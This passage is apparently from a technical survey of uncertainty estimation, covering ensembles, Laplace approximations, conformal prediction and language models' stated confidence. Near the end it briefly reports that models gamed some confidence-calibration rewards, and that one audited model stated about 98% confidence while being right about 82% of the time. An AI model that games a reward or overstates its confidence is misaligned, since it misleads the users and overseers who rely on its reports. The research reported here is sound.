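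MC dropout has a practical advantage because a user can add passes after training, or only for doubtful inputs, while adding a member to an ensemble takes another training run. But more passes only give a more precise measurement of how much the output varies under dropout. In the car study, the five-member ensemble flagged estate cars much better than 20 dropout passes did, despite its larger sampling error. Its members disagreed in a more informative way, which extra dropout passes would not have reproduced.

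### The last-layer Laplace approximation

Other methods avoid repeated sampling altogether. The Laplace approximation starts with an ordinary trained network and measures how sharply the training loss rises when the weights change. A steep rise means that the data determine a weight well, while a shallow one means that other values would have fitted almost as well. The method then approximates the posterior with a Gaussian centred on the trained weights w*:

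p(w | D) ≈ N(w*, H⁻¹)

H is the curvature of the loss, which includes the penalty on large weights. For a single weight, a curvature of 400 gives a standard deviation of 0.05, and a curvature of 4 gives 0.5.

H is a table with one row and one column for each weight. For a network with 11 million weights, H would have more than 100 trillion entries, so the most practical versions treat only the last layer as uncertain. If that layer connects 512 features to ten classes, it has 5,120 weights and H has about 26 million entries. A common shortcut builds H from two smaller tables, which together have about 262,000 entries.

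Developers can apply the method to a network they have already trained. They run the training data through it once more to calculate the curvature, and each query then takes one forward pass. For a choice between two classes, the pass gives a logit m and a set of features φ, and the variance of the logit is v = φᵀH⁻¹φ. A standard approximation turns these into a probability:

p ≈ 1 / (1 + exp(−m / √(1 + πv/8)))

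A logit of 5 gives 99.3% confidence if v is zero, but only 84% if v is 20. Accounting for v also limits overconfidence far from the data, which Hein and colleagues proved is a problem for ordinary ReLU networks. At that distance, multiplying an input by ten multiplies m by about ten and v by about a hundred, so the two effects cancel and the confidence levels off. In this example, it would never go much above 86%. Gillis and Trappenberg credit this fix to a 2020 paper by Kristiadi and colleagues.

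However, the last layer can only detect differences that are present in the features. If earlier layers give an airplane the same features as a dog, v will be as low for the airplane as for the dog.

### Measuring distance in a single pass

Two further single-pass methods try to preserve those differences while the network trains. The spectral-normalized neural Gaussian process (SNGP) limits how much each layer can stretch or squeeze the distances between inputs. Many image networks use residual layers, which add a correction g(x) to their input x. If g can stretch distances by at most a factor c, and c is less than 1, then two inputs a distance d apart have outputs whose distance lies between these limits:

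(1 − c)d ≤ distance between outputs ≤ (1 + c)d

Different inputs therefore cannot end up with identical features, but this guarantee weakens with depth. With c = 0.5, ten layers are guaranteed to preserve only about 0.1% of the original distance. SNGP also replaces the last layer with an approximate Gaussian process, whose variance grows as a new input's features move away from those of the training examples.

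Deep deterministic uncertainty (DDU) places a similar limit on the earlier layers but keeps the ordinary softmax output. After training, the developer runs the training set through the network and calculates the mean and covariance of the features for each class. These define a probability density:

q(z) = π₁ N(z; μ₁, Σ₁) + … + π_K N(z; μ_K, Σ_K)

Here z is the features of a new input, and π_k is the share of training examples in class k. A low density indicates that the input is unfamiliar, while high entropy in the softmax probabilities indicates that it is ambiguous. A photograph of a desk with a lamp on it could therefore score as ambiguous but not unfamiliar.

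DDU also avoids Li and colleagues' objection to methods based on epistemic uncertainty, because an airplane's features can lie far from those of cats and dogs no matter how much training data there is. Gillis and Trappenberg place DDU and related methods, which take little compute, in the top tier for detecting OOD inputs.

The HMC study includes further evidence for this approach. It lists an AUROC of 0.991 on house numbers for an older detector based on the distance between an input's features and the average features of each class, compared with 0.881 for HMC and 0.853 for the ensemble of 50. On the harder CIFAR-100 photographs, the distance-based detector's lead was much smaller, with 0.882 against 0.857 for HMC and 0.853 for the ensemble. Developers often tune such detectors on sample OOD images, so their scores may be higher than they would be on unexpected inputs.

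Flagging an unfamiliar input is easier than estimating how wrong the answer will be. *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty* (Postels et al., 2021) found that single-pass methods detected out-of-distribution inputs well but were poorly calibrated under distribution shift.

Tangsali and colleagues found the same pattern with a related design that uses a Gaussian process as the network's last layer. They trained it on wing sections meeting the air at angles of about −2° to 12° and tested it at angles up to about 2.5° outside that range. Its epistemic uncertainty separated unfamiliar angles from familiar ones with an AUROC of 0.91, compared with 0.77 for MC dropout. But after calibration on familiar angles, the Gaussian process design's typical errors at the new angles were 4.7 times as large as its error bars implied, compared with 2.0 times for MC dropout. MC dropout's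 ratio was lower partly because its predictions were already much less accurate at familiar angles.

A single-pass score may therefore be good enough for choosing which designs to simulate in full, but an engineer should not treat it as a margin of error.

### BatchEnsemble: an ensemble inside one network?

BatchEnsemble aims to get the variety of an ensemble from one training run. All its members share a weight matrix W, and each member i has two short lists of multipliers, r_i and s_i:

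W_i = W ∘ (r_i s_iᵀ)

The symbol ∘ means multiplying each entry of W by the matching entry of the other matrix. For a layer with 512 inputs and 512 outputs, four separate networks need 1,048,576 weights, while a four-member BatchEnsemble needs 266,240.

The method saves a lot of memory but much less arithmetic, because every member still has to multiply W by its own version of the input. The time this takes depends on how much spare capacity the chip has. In *Fast and Reliable Uncertainty Quantification with Neural Network Ensembles*, Thuy and Benoit (2024) used a very small network, and their eight-member version took about 1.5 times as long per query as a single network and 1.85 times as long to train. Zamyatin and colleagues used a much larger network, and training a four-member BatchEnsemble took 61 minutes, compared with 15 for a single network and 75 for four separate ones.

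Studies also disagree about whether the resulting uncertainty is any good.

| | Thuy and Benoit | Blørstad and colleagues | Zamyatin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Images of industrial parts | Tables and time series | Photographs and handwritten digits |
| Main network | 81,000 weights | Two layers of 32 units for tables | 11 million weights |
| Members | 8 | 10 | 4 |
| Starting multipliers | Random signs | Random signs | Gaussian, centred on 1 |
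| Passes through the training data | 300 | 500 | 75 |
| Result | Matched a deep ensemble | Mostly matched a deep ensemble | Behaved like a single network |

Thuy and Benoit trained models on five types of part and tested them on those five and ten others. BatchEnsemble classified 98.7% of the familiar parts correctly, compared with 98.5% for a deep ensemble and 97.7% for a single network, and it was better than the deep ensemble at rejecting the unfamiliar parts. In the study by Zamyatin and colleagues, BatchEnsemble flagged house numbers with an AUROC of 0.888, slightly below the single network's 0.893 and well below the deep ensemble's 0.924. On handwritten digits, its members had nearly identical weights and almost never disagreed.

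Thuy and Benoit also tried four members and still found BatchEnsemble comparable to a deep ensemble of the same size, so the number of members probably does not explain the conflict. Zamyatin and colleagues suspect scale, because the original BatchEnsemble study used larger networks and trained them for longer. But the two studies with favourable results used much smaller networks, so network size alone cannot explain the conflict. Training time might explain it, because both favourable studies made at least four times as many passes through their data.

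Blørstad and colleagues suggest that the problem lies with convolutional networks, the usual kind for images. These networks apply the same weights at every position in the picture, which may leave the members less room to differ. The researchers acknowledge that this does not explain the failure on handwritten digits, where the network was not convolutional. The explanation also fits poorly with Thuy and Benoit's success, since they used a convolutional network.

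The starting multipliers are a more promising explanation. With random signs, each multiplier starts at either +1 or −1, so any two members begin with opposite signs on about half of their weights. Zamyatin and colleagues drew the multipliers from a Gaussian with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5, which makes about 98% of them positive. Two members therefore begin with the same sign on about 91% of their weights, and training may never make them differ much. Thuy and Benoit chose random signs because the inventors of BatchEnsemble had reported that these often make the members more varied. The difference in starting multipliers would explain the results on both digits and photographs, but none of the three studies varied the starting multipliers alone.

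The favourable results also deserve somewhat less weight. On several of the small datasets that Blørstad and colleagues used, a single network did about as well as any ensemble, so matching a deep ensemble there was easy. On the house prices with extreme values, BatchEnsemble predicted about as accurately as the deep ensemble, but its epistemic uncertainty was 0.073, compared with the deep ensemble's 0.386.

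A developer can check whether an ensemble behaves like a single model by measuring how much its members disagree on a sample of unfamiliar inputs. On images of house numbers, mutual information, a measure of this disagreement, averaged 0.010 for the BatchEnsemble that behaved like a single model and 0.277 for the deep ensemble.

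## The case for conformal prediction

A hospital that has an uncertainty score still has to decide which values should trigger an alarm. If an ensemble's mutual information on a chest X-ray is 0.3 bits, the hospital can't tell from that number alone how many ordinary X-rays would score as high. Conformal prediction estimates this by comparing the new score with scores from held-out data. It can turn any score into prediction sets or alarms with a guaranteed error rate.

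Supporters argue that this guarantee is worth more than a higher AUROC. A clinic that photographs 2,000 patients a day and caps false alarms at 5% can expect at most about 100 needless reviews a day, or five hours of work at three minutes each. Raising the AUROC from 0.88 to 0.92 would not give the clinic such an estimate. The guarantee holds even if the network is badly overconfident, and it takes almost no extra compute. But it requires the inputs in use to resemble the held-out ones, and critics reply that unfamiliar inputs violate this assumption.

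### Split conformal prediction step by step

Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, describe the most widely used version, split conformal prediction. For a classifier that has already finished training, it works as follows:

1. Set aside n labelled calibration examples.
2. Give each one a score that is high when the network is badly wrong, such as 1 minus the probability of the correct class.
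3. Choose an error rate α and sort the scores from smallest to largest. The threshold is the score at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.
4. For a new input, return every class whose score is at or below the threshold.

With 99 calibration examples and a target of 90% coverage, the threshold is the 90th smallest score, because (99 + 1) × 0.9 = 90. If that score is 0.85, the prediction set contains every class with a probability of at least 15%. A photograph with probabilities of 70% for hives, 20% for shingles and 10% for cellulitis would get the set {hives, shingles}, while one with 97%, 2% and 1% would get {hives}. A doctor can read a larger set as a sign of greater uncertainty.

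If the new photograph comes from the same source as the 99 calibration examples, its correct label's score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking (ignoring ties). That score has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, and in those cases the set contains the correct label. This proof doesn't depend on how the network works or how good it is.

Split conformal prediction takes very little compute. If the network takes 10 milliseconds per photograph, calibration takes about a second, and Gillis and Trappenberg rate the added compute per query as negligible. An older version, full conformal prediction, needs no held-out data, but it trains a new model for every candidate label of every new input, so a ten-class classifier would need ten training runs per query. Split conformal prediction avoids those runs by setting aside some of the data for calibration.

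The 90% figure is an average over all the calibration sets a clinic might have collected, but a clinic has only one. With 99 examples, the long-run coverage from a particular set is usually between about 83% and 95%. With 1,000, it is usually between 88% and 92%. Angelopoulos and Bates recommend about 1,000 examples for most purposes.

### Turning a score into an alarm

The same ranking argument works for flagging OOD inputs. Here the score depends only on the input, so the calibration examples need no labels, although someone must make sure that they are all familiar. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, study this quantity:

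p = (1 + number of calibration scores at least as extreme as the new one) / (n + 1)

A small p-value means that few familiar inputs look as strange as the new one. If the new input is familiar, the chance that its p-value is at or below any level α is at most α. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) gives the resulting rule of flagging an input when p ≤ α, which keeps the false-alarm rate at or below α. With 99 calibration examples and α = 5%, an input is flagged when at most four calibration scores are at least as extreme as its own, because (1 + 4)/100 = 0.05.

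With n calibration examples, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(n + 1). For 99 examples that is 1%, so an alarm set to 0.1% would never go off. A 0.1% false-alarm rate takes at least 999 examples, and with exactly 999, the alarm goes off only for inputs more extreme than all of them. A single stray image in the calibration set, such as an X-ray of a limb among chest X-rays, could therefore keep the alarm from going off for any less extreme input.

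Even 999 calibration examples give only loose control over a single hospital's false-alarm rate. About one hospital in seven would have an actual rate above 0.2%, twice the target, because its most extreme calibration example happened not to be very extreme. Bates and colleagues warn of such "unlucky" calibration sets and offer adjusted p-values valid for a chosen share of users, such as 95%, though the alarm may then catch fewer OOD inputs. *Beyond Validity* (2026) gives a rule of thumb for the error. If a share u of familiar inputs is at least as extreme as the new one, the relative error in estimating u from n calibration examples is about 1/√(nu).

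| Target false-alarm rate | Fewest calibration examples | Examples for a relative error of about 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19 | 2,000 |
| 1% | 99 | 10,000 |
| 0.1% | 999 | 100,000 |

Running 100,000 photographs through the network in this example would take about 17 minutes, but collecting them and checking that every one is familiar could take a hospital years.

The guarantee does not limit the share of alarms that are false, which was 89% in the earlier example with 1% of inputs OOD. Bates and colleagues prove that the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, a standard statistical method, can limit that share on average over calibration sets. The procedure sorts the p-values of m inputs, finds the largest k for which the kth smallest is at most kα/m, and flags the k inputs with the smallest p-values. To flag 60 of 10,000 inputs with at most 10% of the alarms false on average, their p-values must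 be 0.0006 or lower, which requires at least 1,666 calibration examples.

Some other standard methods fail because, as *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains, p-values that share a calibration set are not independent. Fisher's method, for example, combines the p-values from a batch to test whether it contains anything unfamiliar. Bates and colleagues show that if the batch is three times as large as the calibration set, and both are large, the method's false-alarm rate is 20.5% instead of the intended 5%.

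### When new data differ from the calibration data

The ranking argument requires exchangeability, which means that reordering the calibration examples and the new one would not change their joint probability. Independent draws from one source meet this requirement, but photographs from two hospitals usually don't. *KMM-CP* (2026) calls the assumption "rarely realistic in practice".

*Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) measured how coverage changes when test inputs are distributed differently from calibration inputs. The researchers fitted a simple model to a quarter of 1,503 aerofoil noise measurements and used another quarter to calibrate intervals for 90% coverage. Over 5,000 random splits, the intervals contained the true value 90.2% of the time on ordinary test data. The researchers then resampled the test data to favour certain frequencies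 and airflow conditions, without changing how noise depended on them. Coverage fell to 82.2%, so the intervals missed the true value nearly twice as often.

Semantic shift reduces coverage more. A classifier with only cat and dog labels cannot include the correct label for an airplane in its prediction set, so its coverage on airplanes is zero at every threshold.

The exchangeability assumption is less restrictive for alarms, because only the familiar inputs have to be exchangeable with the calibration set. The alarm is meant to detect OOD inputs by their mismatch with that set. But if a hospital replaces its scanner, every new X-ray may look slightly unusual, and false alarms could rise far above 5% even though the classifier still classifies the images correctly. The guarantee also doesn't limit how many OOD inputs the alarm misses.

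### Subgroups and weak scores

A guarantee can hold on average yet fail completely in a subgroup. In an example from Angelopoulos and Bates, 90% of people belong to group A and 10% to group B. Prediction sets that always contain the right answer for group A and never do for group B have 90% coverage. Similarly, if children made up 10% of patients, an alarm with a 5% false-alarm rate could flag half of the children and no adults.

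The usual remedy is to calibrate each group separately, which multiplies the data needed. For the dermatology classifier with 26 conditions, 1,000 examples per condition would mean 26,000 labelled photographs, and 1,000 photographs of a rare disease may not exist. Separate calibration also guarantees coverage only for groups defined in advance. No method can guarantee useful coverage for every individual input without further assumptions.

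Conformal prediction also cannot make a weak score better at separating familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones. It replaces each score with its rank among the calibration scores, which never reverses the order of two inputs, so it cannot meaningfully improve the AUROC. If the scores were random numbers, the alarm would still meet its 5% limit on familiar inputs, but it would catch only 5% of the unfamiliar ones. For Hein and colleagues' object classifier, conformal calibration could have guaranteed the 5% false-alarm rate, but the alarm would still have missed about 78% of house numbers.

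Angelopoulos and Bates applied the method to a model that detects toxic comments, using non-toxic comments for calibration. With false alarms limited to 10%, the system caught 70% of the toxic comments. The conformal guarantee covered only the false alarm limit, and the share of toxic comments caught depended on how well the underlying model recognised toxicity.

Conformal prediction therefore complements the other methods. A developer can calibrate the disagreement of an ensemble, the spread from MC dropout or a feature distance in the same way, and extra compute may raise the catch rate at the same false-alarm rate. *iDECODe* (Kaur, Jha and colleagues, 2022) instead introduces a new score for a conformal OOD detector, based on whether a network's response to transformed inputs follows the pattern it learned on familiar data. Gillis and Trappenberg give conformal prediction no rating for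 OOD detection because it aims at coverage and takes its score from another method.

### Reweighting the calibration data

Supporters have an answer to covariate shift, which is to give more weight to the calibration examples that resemble the new data. The weight of an input x is its likelihood ratio:

w(x) = probability of x in use / probability of x in the calibration data

Angelopoulos and Bates describe an MRI system that was calibrated on equal numbers of infants and adults, although only 5% of the patients it is used on are infants. Each infant scan would get a weight of 5/50 = 0.1 and each adult scan 95/50 = 1.9. The threshold is then the score below which 90% of the total weight lies, counting the new input's weight as if its score were infinitely high. In the aerofoil experiment, the correct weights brought coverage back from 82.2% to 90.8%.

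Weighting makes the calibration set effectively smaller. A common formula for the effective sample size is (w₁ + … + wₙ)² / (w₁² + … + wₙ²). For 500 infant and 500 adult scans it gives about 552, so the shift reduces the effective sample size by nearly half. *Conformal calibration and look-elsewhere effect in anomaly detection for new-physics searches* (2026) reports a similar loss in particle physics, where weighting roughly doubled the calibration data needed to reach a given smallest p-value. The loss can be much larger. In an example from *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026), one rare kind of input becomes 21 times as common in use, and any bound that scales with the largest weight effectively divides the size of the calibration set by 21.

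For the weighted guarantee to hold, the relationship between inputs and labels must not change, the weights must be correct, and every kind of input that occurs in use must have had some chance of appearing in the calibration data. Developers can estimate the weights from a large collection of unlabelled new inputs, but the guarantee is exact only for the true weights.

The third assumption excludes inputs that are entirely new. An input that is merely rare in the calibration data gets a large weight, which makes the method very conservative. If 99 calibration examples each have a weight of 1 and the new input has a weight of 12, the new input holds 12/111 = 10.8% of the total. That is more than the permitted 10%, so the method returns every possible label. This is a reasonable way to express uncertainty about a rare but known disease. But if a classifier of cats and dogs is shown an airplane,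 the likelihood ratio has no finite value, and even the full list of labels omits the correct one.

*Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) takes a different approach and allows any kind of shift. The developer fixes the weights in advance, for example by giving older examples less weight, and accepts some loss of coverage. *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (2023) writes the bound in this form:

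coverage ≥ 1 − α − (v₁d₁ + … + vₙdₙ)

Here vᵢ is example i's weight divided by one plus the sum of all the weights. The distance dᵢ measures how much the joint distribution of the data would change if example i and the new input were swapped, from 0 (no change) to 1 (complete change). If every distance were 0.05, coverage would fall by at most 5 percentage points, to 85%. The bound would drop below zero, and so provide no guarantee, if every distance were close to 1.

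Nobody knows these distances in practice. Angelopoulos and Bates applied a sliding window of recent examples to temperature forecasts, and coverage recovered quickly after an abrupt change in the data, but they could not calculate a formal bound. Discounting old data also limits how low the error rate can be set. If each example counts 1% less than the one after it, the weights never add up to more than 99, however long the record is. The smallest error rate with a finite threshold is 1/(99 + 1) = 1%, so this scheme could not support an alarm with a 0.1% error rate.

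### Language models: where the compute goes

Conformal prediction can work on a language model's whole answers or on single tokens, the words or pieces of words that make up an answer. *Conformal Prediction Sets for Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (Kotla and Kotla, 2025) applied it to single tokens, using a model with 2 billion weights and a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens. Ordinary conformal sets for the next token contained 847 candidates on average, too many to be useful. Removing tokens that almost never occur and sharpening the probabilities cut the average to 4.3, with 89.7% coverage.

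The method added less than 1 millisecond per token to a forward pass of about 15 milliseconds, an overhead of under 7%. Calibration on 3,000 examples took about 45 seconds. The coverage results are less convincing than these timings, because coverage fell to 72% with stronger sharpening. The guarantee holds for any score, so this drop should not have happened if the researchers recalibrated the threshold correctly.

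A set of likely next tokens also gives little information about whether an answer is true. For a sentence that began "The capital of France is", the set contained "Paris", "the", "a" and "located". This set reflects uncertainty about how to phrase the sentence, and it would look much the same if the model strongly favored the wrong city.

*LLMs Uncertainty Quantification via Adaptive Conformal Semantic Entropy* (Karimi, Meyappan and Samavi, 2026) compares whole answers. Its method samples ten answers to each question, groups them by meaning, and calculates a version of semantic entropy, which measures how much the answers differ in meaning. The method raises this score when the groups look unreliable, and abstains if the result is above a conformal threshold. Karimi and colleagues timed it on a model with 8 billion weights.

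| Step | Seconds per question |
|---|---|
| One ordinary answer | 0.86 |
| Sampling ten answers | 4.21 |
| Grouping and scoring them | 1.26 |
| Full method | 5.47 |

The full method took 6.4 times as long as one ordinary answer, and sampling accounted for 77% of that time. The conformal step only compares the score with a stored threshold. The two studies used different models and chips, but the difference between their overheads, 7% and 540%, comes mainly from how each method obtains its score.

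Karimi and colleagues prove a limit on how many correct answers the system rejects, although they describe it as a limit on errors among the accepted answers. Suppose a model answers 600 of 1,000 questions correctly and α is 10%. The theorem ensures that the system accepts at least about 540 of the 600 correct answers. The system could also accept all 400 wrong ones, and then more than 40% of the accepted answers would be wrong.

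Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models*, address the quantity that users care about more, which is how often the model is right when it chooses to answer. Their score comes from a single answer and the model's internal activity while producing it, so it needs no repeated sampling, though it does need access to the model's internals. Their bound is:

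share correct when answering ≥ (share of correct answers kept × accuracy) / (share of questions answered + 1/(n + 1))

For a model with 60% accuracy, 999 calibration questions and a threshold that lets it answer half of all questions, the bound is about 90% if the score keeps 75% of the correct answers. A useless score would keep only 50% of them, and the bound would be 60%, no better than answering everything. In tests on six datasets, the answers given under this method were correct 75.0% of the time on average. The bound is only approximate when there are few calibration questions, because the derivation treats accuracy on those questions as the model's exact accuracy.

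More sampling can make prediction sets more informative without changing the coverage target. *Conformal Prediction Beyond the Seen* (Noorani, Kiyani et al., 2025) builds sets from sampled answers and adds an entry, "everything else", for cases where the correct answer might not be among them. If the samples include the correct answer for only 70% of questions, then 90% coverage requires at least 20% of the sets to contain "everything else", and those sets are nearly useless. Drawing more samples reduces that share, but each additional sample helps less. The method therefore stops sampling a question once another sample is unlikely to add much, which leaves more of the budget for questions where new answers keep appearing.

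## The case for asking the language model itself

Asking a language model how sure it is takes far less compute than sampling several answers to each question. The user requests a percentage along with the answer, which adds a few tokens to the reply. Researchers call this percentage verbalized confidence. The method requires no second network and no access to the model's internals, so it also works with commercial models whose developers reveal only the text of an answer.

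Supporters add that a model may be well placed to assess its own answers. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, suggest that the internal representations a model uses to solve a problem also help it estimate its chance of success. Sceptics reply that a stated percentage is only generated text. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) argues that a model has learned how people express confidence, which may not match how often the model is right. Experiments can test whether they match by comparing the model's stated confidence with its accuracy.

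### A number, a phrase or the probability of "true"

The simplest method is to ask the model for a numerical confidence rating. *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (Tao, Dong and colleagues, 2025) used a prompt that requested a short step-by-step explanation, an answer, and a confidence level from 0 to 100.

A model can also express uncertainty in words. Tao and colleagues had a second language model read each reply and estimate how much confidence its wording conveyed. In the examples they gave this second model, an answer beginning "I think" scored 0.8 and one beginning "I'm not really sure about this" scored 0.6. Such phrases suit ordinary conversation, but scoring them takes a call to another model. *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (2026) warns that the interpretation of these phrases varies between subject areas and cultures, so a single table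 for converting them into numbers may not work everywhere.

The third method, P(True), estimates confidence from a token probability instead of the model's written text. *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words* (2022) illustrates it with the question "What is 952 − 55?" and the model's answer, 897. The researcher adds "True/false:" after the answer and records the probability the model gives "True" as the next token. This requires another short pass through the model, and the model's developer must make token probabilities available.

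Early results were mixed. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) cites work from 2022 in which models expressed calibrated confidence when prompted appropriately. It also cites a 2023 study by Xiong and colleagues in which stated confidence was often too high, though more capable models tended to be better calibrated. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) cites a review by Steyvers and Peters, who found stated confidence less reliable than confidence recovered from token probabilities. Models have changed a great deal since most of these experiments.

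### Eighty models on one test

Tao and colleagues ran the largest of the more recent comparisons, with 80 models and MMLU-Pro, a set of 12,032 multiple-choice questions on subjects from physics to law. They took three scores from each reply: the stated number, the judge's reading of the wording, and the average probability of the reply's tokens:

token confidence = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

The geometric mean of three token probabilities of 90%, 50% and 80% is 71%. For four of the models, the table shows AUROC for separating right answers from wrong ones, followed by expected calibration error (ECE).

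| Model | AUROC: number | AUROC: phrase | AUROC: tokens | ECE: number | ECE: phrase | ECE: tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.526 | 0.763 | 0.570 | 0.663 | 0.356 | 0.579 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.748 | 0.748 | 0.684 | 0.176 | 0.166 | 0.074 |
| Grok-3 beta | 0.790 | 0.774 | 0.703 | 0.081 | 0.097 | 0.164 |
| Qwen3-235B, reasoning | 0.778 | 0.762 | 0.761 | 0.025 | 0.015 | 0.048 |

Averaged over all 80 models, phrases beat the next-best method by about 10% on both measures, so Tao and colleagues recommend them. But much of the advantage comes from small models that often failed to follow the instructions. The judge gave their malformed replies low confidence, and many of those replies were wrong, so the phrase score partly measured bad formatting. In many of the strongest models, the number ranked answers as well as the phrase did, without requiring a judge.

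The token score was also at a disadvantage because it covered the whole reply, including the explanation, and so partly measured uncertainty about wording. For GPT-4.1 it was better calibrated than the stated number but worse at ranking answers. A developer with labelled questions may be better off with the stated number, because poor calibration is easier to fix than poor ranking. Khan and T (2026), in *One Model, Two Precisions*, fitted a simple curve to 4,199 labelled questions for a model with 0.6 billion weights. The raw top probability had an ECE of 0.181, while a recalibrated score based on the entropy of the answer options had an ECE of 0.032. Such a curve, like conformal calibration, cannot fix a low AUROC.

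Khan and T cite the 80-model study but tested only scores based on option probabilities. The entropy of those probabilities, which needs no extra pass, detected wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.682. Running a second copy of the model at lower numerical precision and measuring the disagreement gave 0.684. A second pass at the original precision, with the answer options in a different order, gave 0.732. An extra pass may therefore be useful, but the benefit depends on what changes from the first pass.

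Letting a model reason at length before answering also improved its stated confidence. For Qwen3-4B, reasoning raised the AUROC of the stated confidence from 0.691 to 0.783 and cut its ECE from 0.370 to 0.165, but it also raised accuracy from 53% to 77%. If the model was overconfident at every confidence level, these figures imply that its average stated confidence was about 90% without reasoning and 93% with it. The ECE would then have fallen because accuracy rose, since average confidence did not fall. The higher AUROC is still a real gain in uncertainty estimation, because it means that stated confidence better separated correct answers from incorrect ones, but the reasoning took many more tokens than stating the confidence.

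### Results from 2026

ffrench-Constant and colleagues tested 15 models on 200 private multiple-choice questions, running each model three times. Some questions required spatial reasoning or precise arithmetic. Others asked for a particular word in a well-known book, or for facts that no model could know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day. The researchers used the Brier score, or average squared error, for which lower is better.

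Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 0.103, compared with 0.105 for a human volunteer who had internet access and one minute per question. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.367. Random guessing among four options with a stated confidence of 25% would score 0.1875 on average, and five of the 15 models did worse.

A well-calibrated model can score above 0.1875, because the Brier score also depends on how well a model separates right answers from wrong ones. For example, a model that is right half the time and always reports 50% confidence is perfectly calibrated but scores 0.25. No calibrated model can have an expected score above 0.25, so the result for Flash-Lite indicates serious miscalibration. Its stated confidence clustered near 25% or between 80% and 100%.

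Newer models still differ widely in how well their stated confidence matches their accuracy. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) audited models from six developers on questions that they answered as agents, systems that act over several steps. GPT-5.6-sol gave almost every answer a confidence of at least 90%. Its confidence averaged about 98%, but it was right about 82% of the time. When nearly every answer comes with about the same confidence, a user has little basis for choosing which ones to check. Claude Fable 5 was close to calibrated when the evidence was clean and mildly overconfident when it was buried.

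Confidence is harder to estimate for long tasks because errors at different steps are related. When each of ten steps has a 95% chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is about 60% if errors are independent, but 95% if they always occur together. Calibrated confidence at each step therefore isn't enough to calculate confidence in the whole task. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on tasks of up to 50 steps. The models' stated confidence did not consistently beat a baseline that used only the step number, and averaging over all steps hid overconfidence late in the task.

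Developers' own reports may focus more on false statements than on percentages. For example, according to the third-party summary *Honesty & Hallucinations*, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview evaluates factual hallucinations, hallucinations about the model's input, and resistance to false premises. It also treats calibration, including not guessing when confidence is low, as part of honesty. A lower hallucination rate helps anyone relying on the model, but it does not show that the model's stated confidence is calibrated.

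### Training with a squared-error reward

Developers can also train a model to report its confidence more accurately. Reasoning models usually learn through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems and training strengthens whatever earns a high reward. If the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the model's stated confidence doesn't affect the reward, and guessing never earns less than declining to answer.

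Damani and colleagues added a penalty for inaccurate confidence. With c = 1 for a right answer, c = 0 for a wrong one, and stated confidence q between 0 and 1, the reward is:

reward = c − (q − c)²

The squared term is the Brier score for a single answer. It is a proper scoring rule, which means that reporting the true probability gives the best expected score. For example, if a model's answer has a 60% chance of being right, the model gets its best expected score by reporting 60%.

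| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.20 |
| 90% | 0.99 | −0.81 | 0.27 |
| 60% | 0.84 | −0.36 | 0.36 |
| 30% | 0.51 | −0.09 | 0.27 |

If an answer has probability p of being right and the model states confidence q, the expected reward is p² − (q − p)². This is highest when q equals p, and the maximum, p², rises with p, so the model does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and stating its true probability. A deliberately wrong answer given with 0% confidence would avoid the penalty but earn zero reward, compared with an expected 0.36 for an honest attempt with a 60% chance of being right.

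Other proper scoring rules can fail this test. The logarithmic rule replaces the squared penalty with the negative logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome. In the 60% case, the expected reward for an honest attempt would be about −0.07, so the model would score higher by giving an answer certain to be wrong and reporting 0% confidence. Damani and colleagues prove that bounded rules avoid this problem if the reward for correctness is large enough. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) found that models gamed some confidence rewards on practical datasets.

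*Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) derives the same squared-error reward from users' tolerance for risk. Suppose a user wants an answer only when the model's stated confidence q is at least t. A right answer scores 2(1 − t), a wrong one scores −2t, and abstention scores 0. Averaging over all values of t from 0 to 1 gives 2qc − q², where c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Because c² = c, this equals c − (q − c)². The model can then state one percentage, and cautious and tolerant users can each apply their own threshold to it.

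Damani and colleagues trained a model with 7 billion weights on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions require facts from more than one paragraph. They removed one or both of the relevant paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions so the model would often lack the evidence it needed. The table compares stated confidence after training with and without the penalty, along with three alternatives applied to the model trained without it. The last two columns are averages over six other question sets.

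| Source of confidence | HotpotQA AUROC | HotpotQA ECE | Other sets AUROC | Other sets ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated, trained for correctness only | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Stated, trained with the penalty | 0.69 | 0.03 | 0.68 | 0.21 |
| Probability of the answer's tokens | 0.72 | 0.36 | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| Separate 7-billion-weight classifier | 0.66 | 0.07 | 0.58 | 0.24 |
| Linear probe of internal activations | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.53 | 0.38 |

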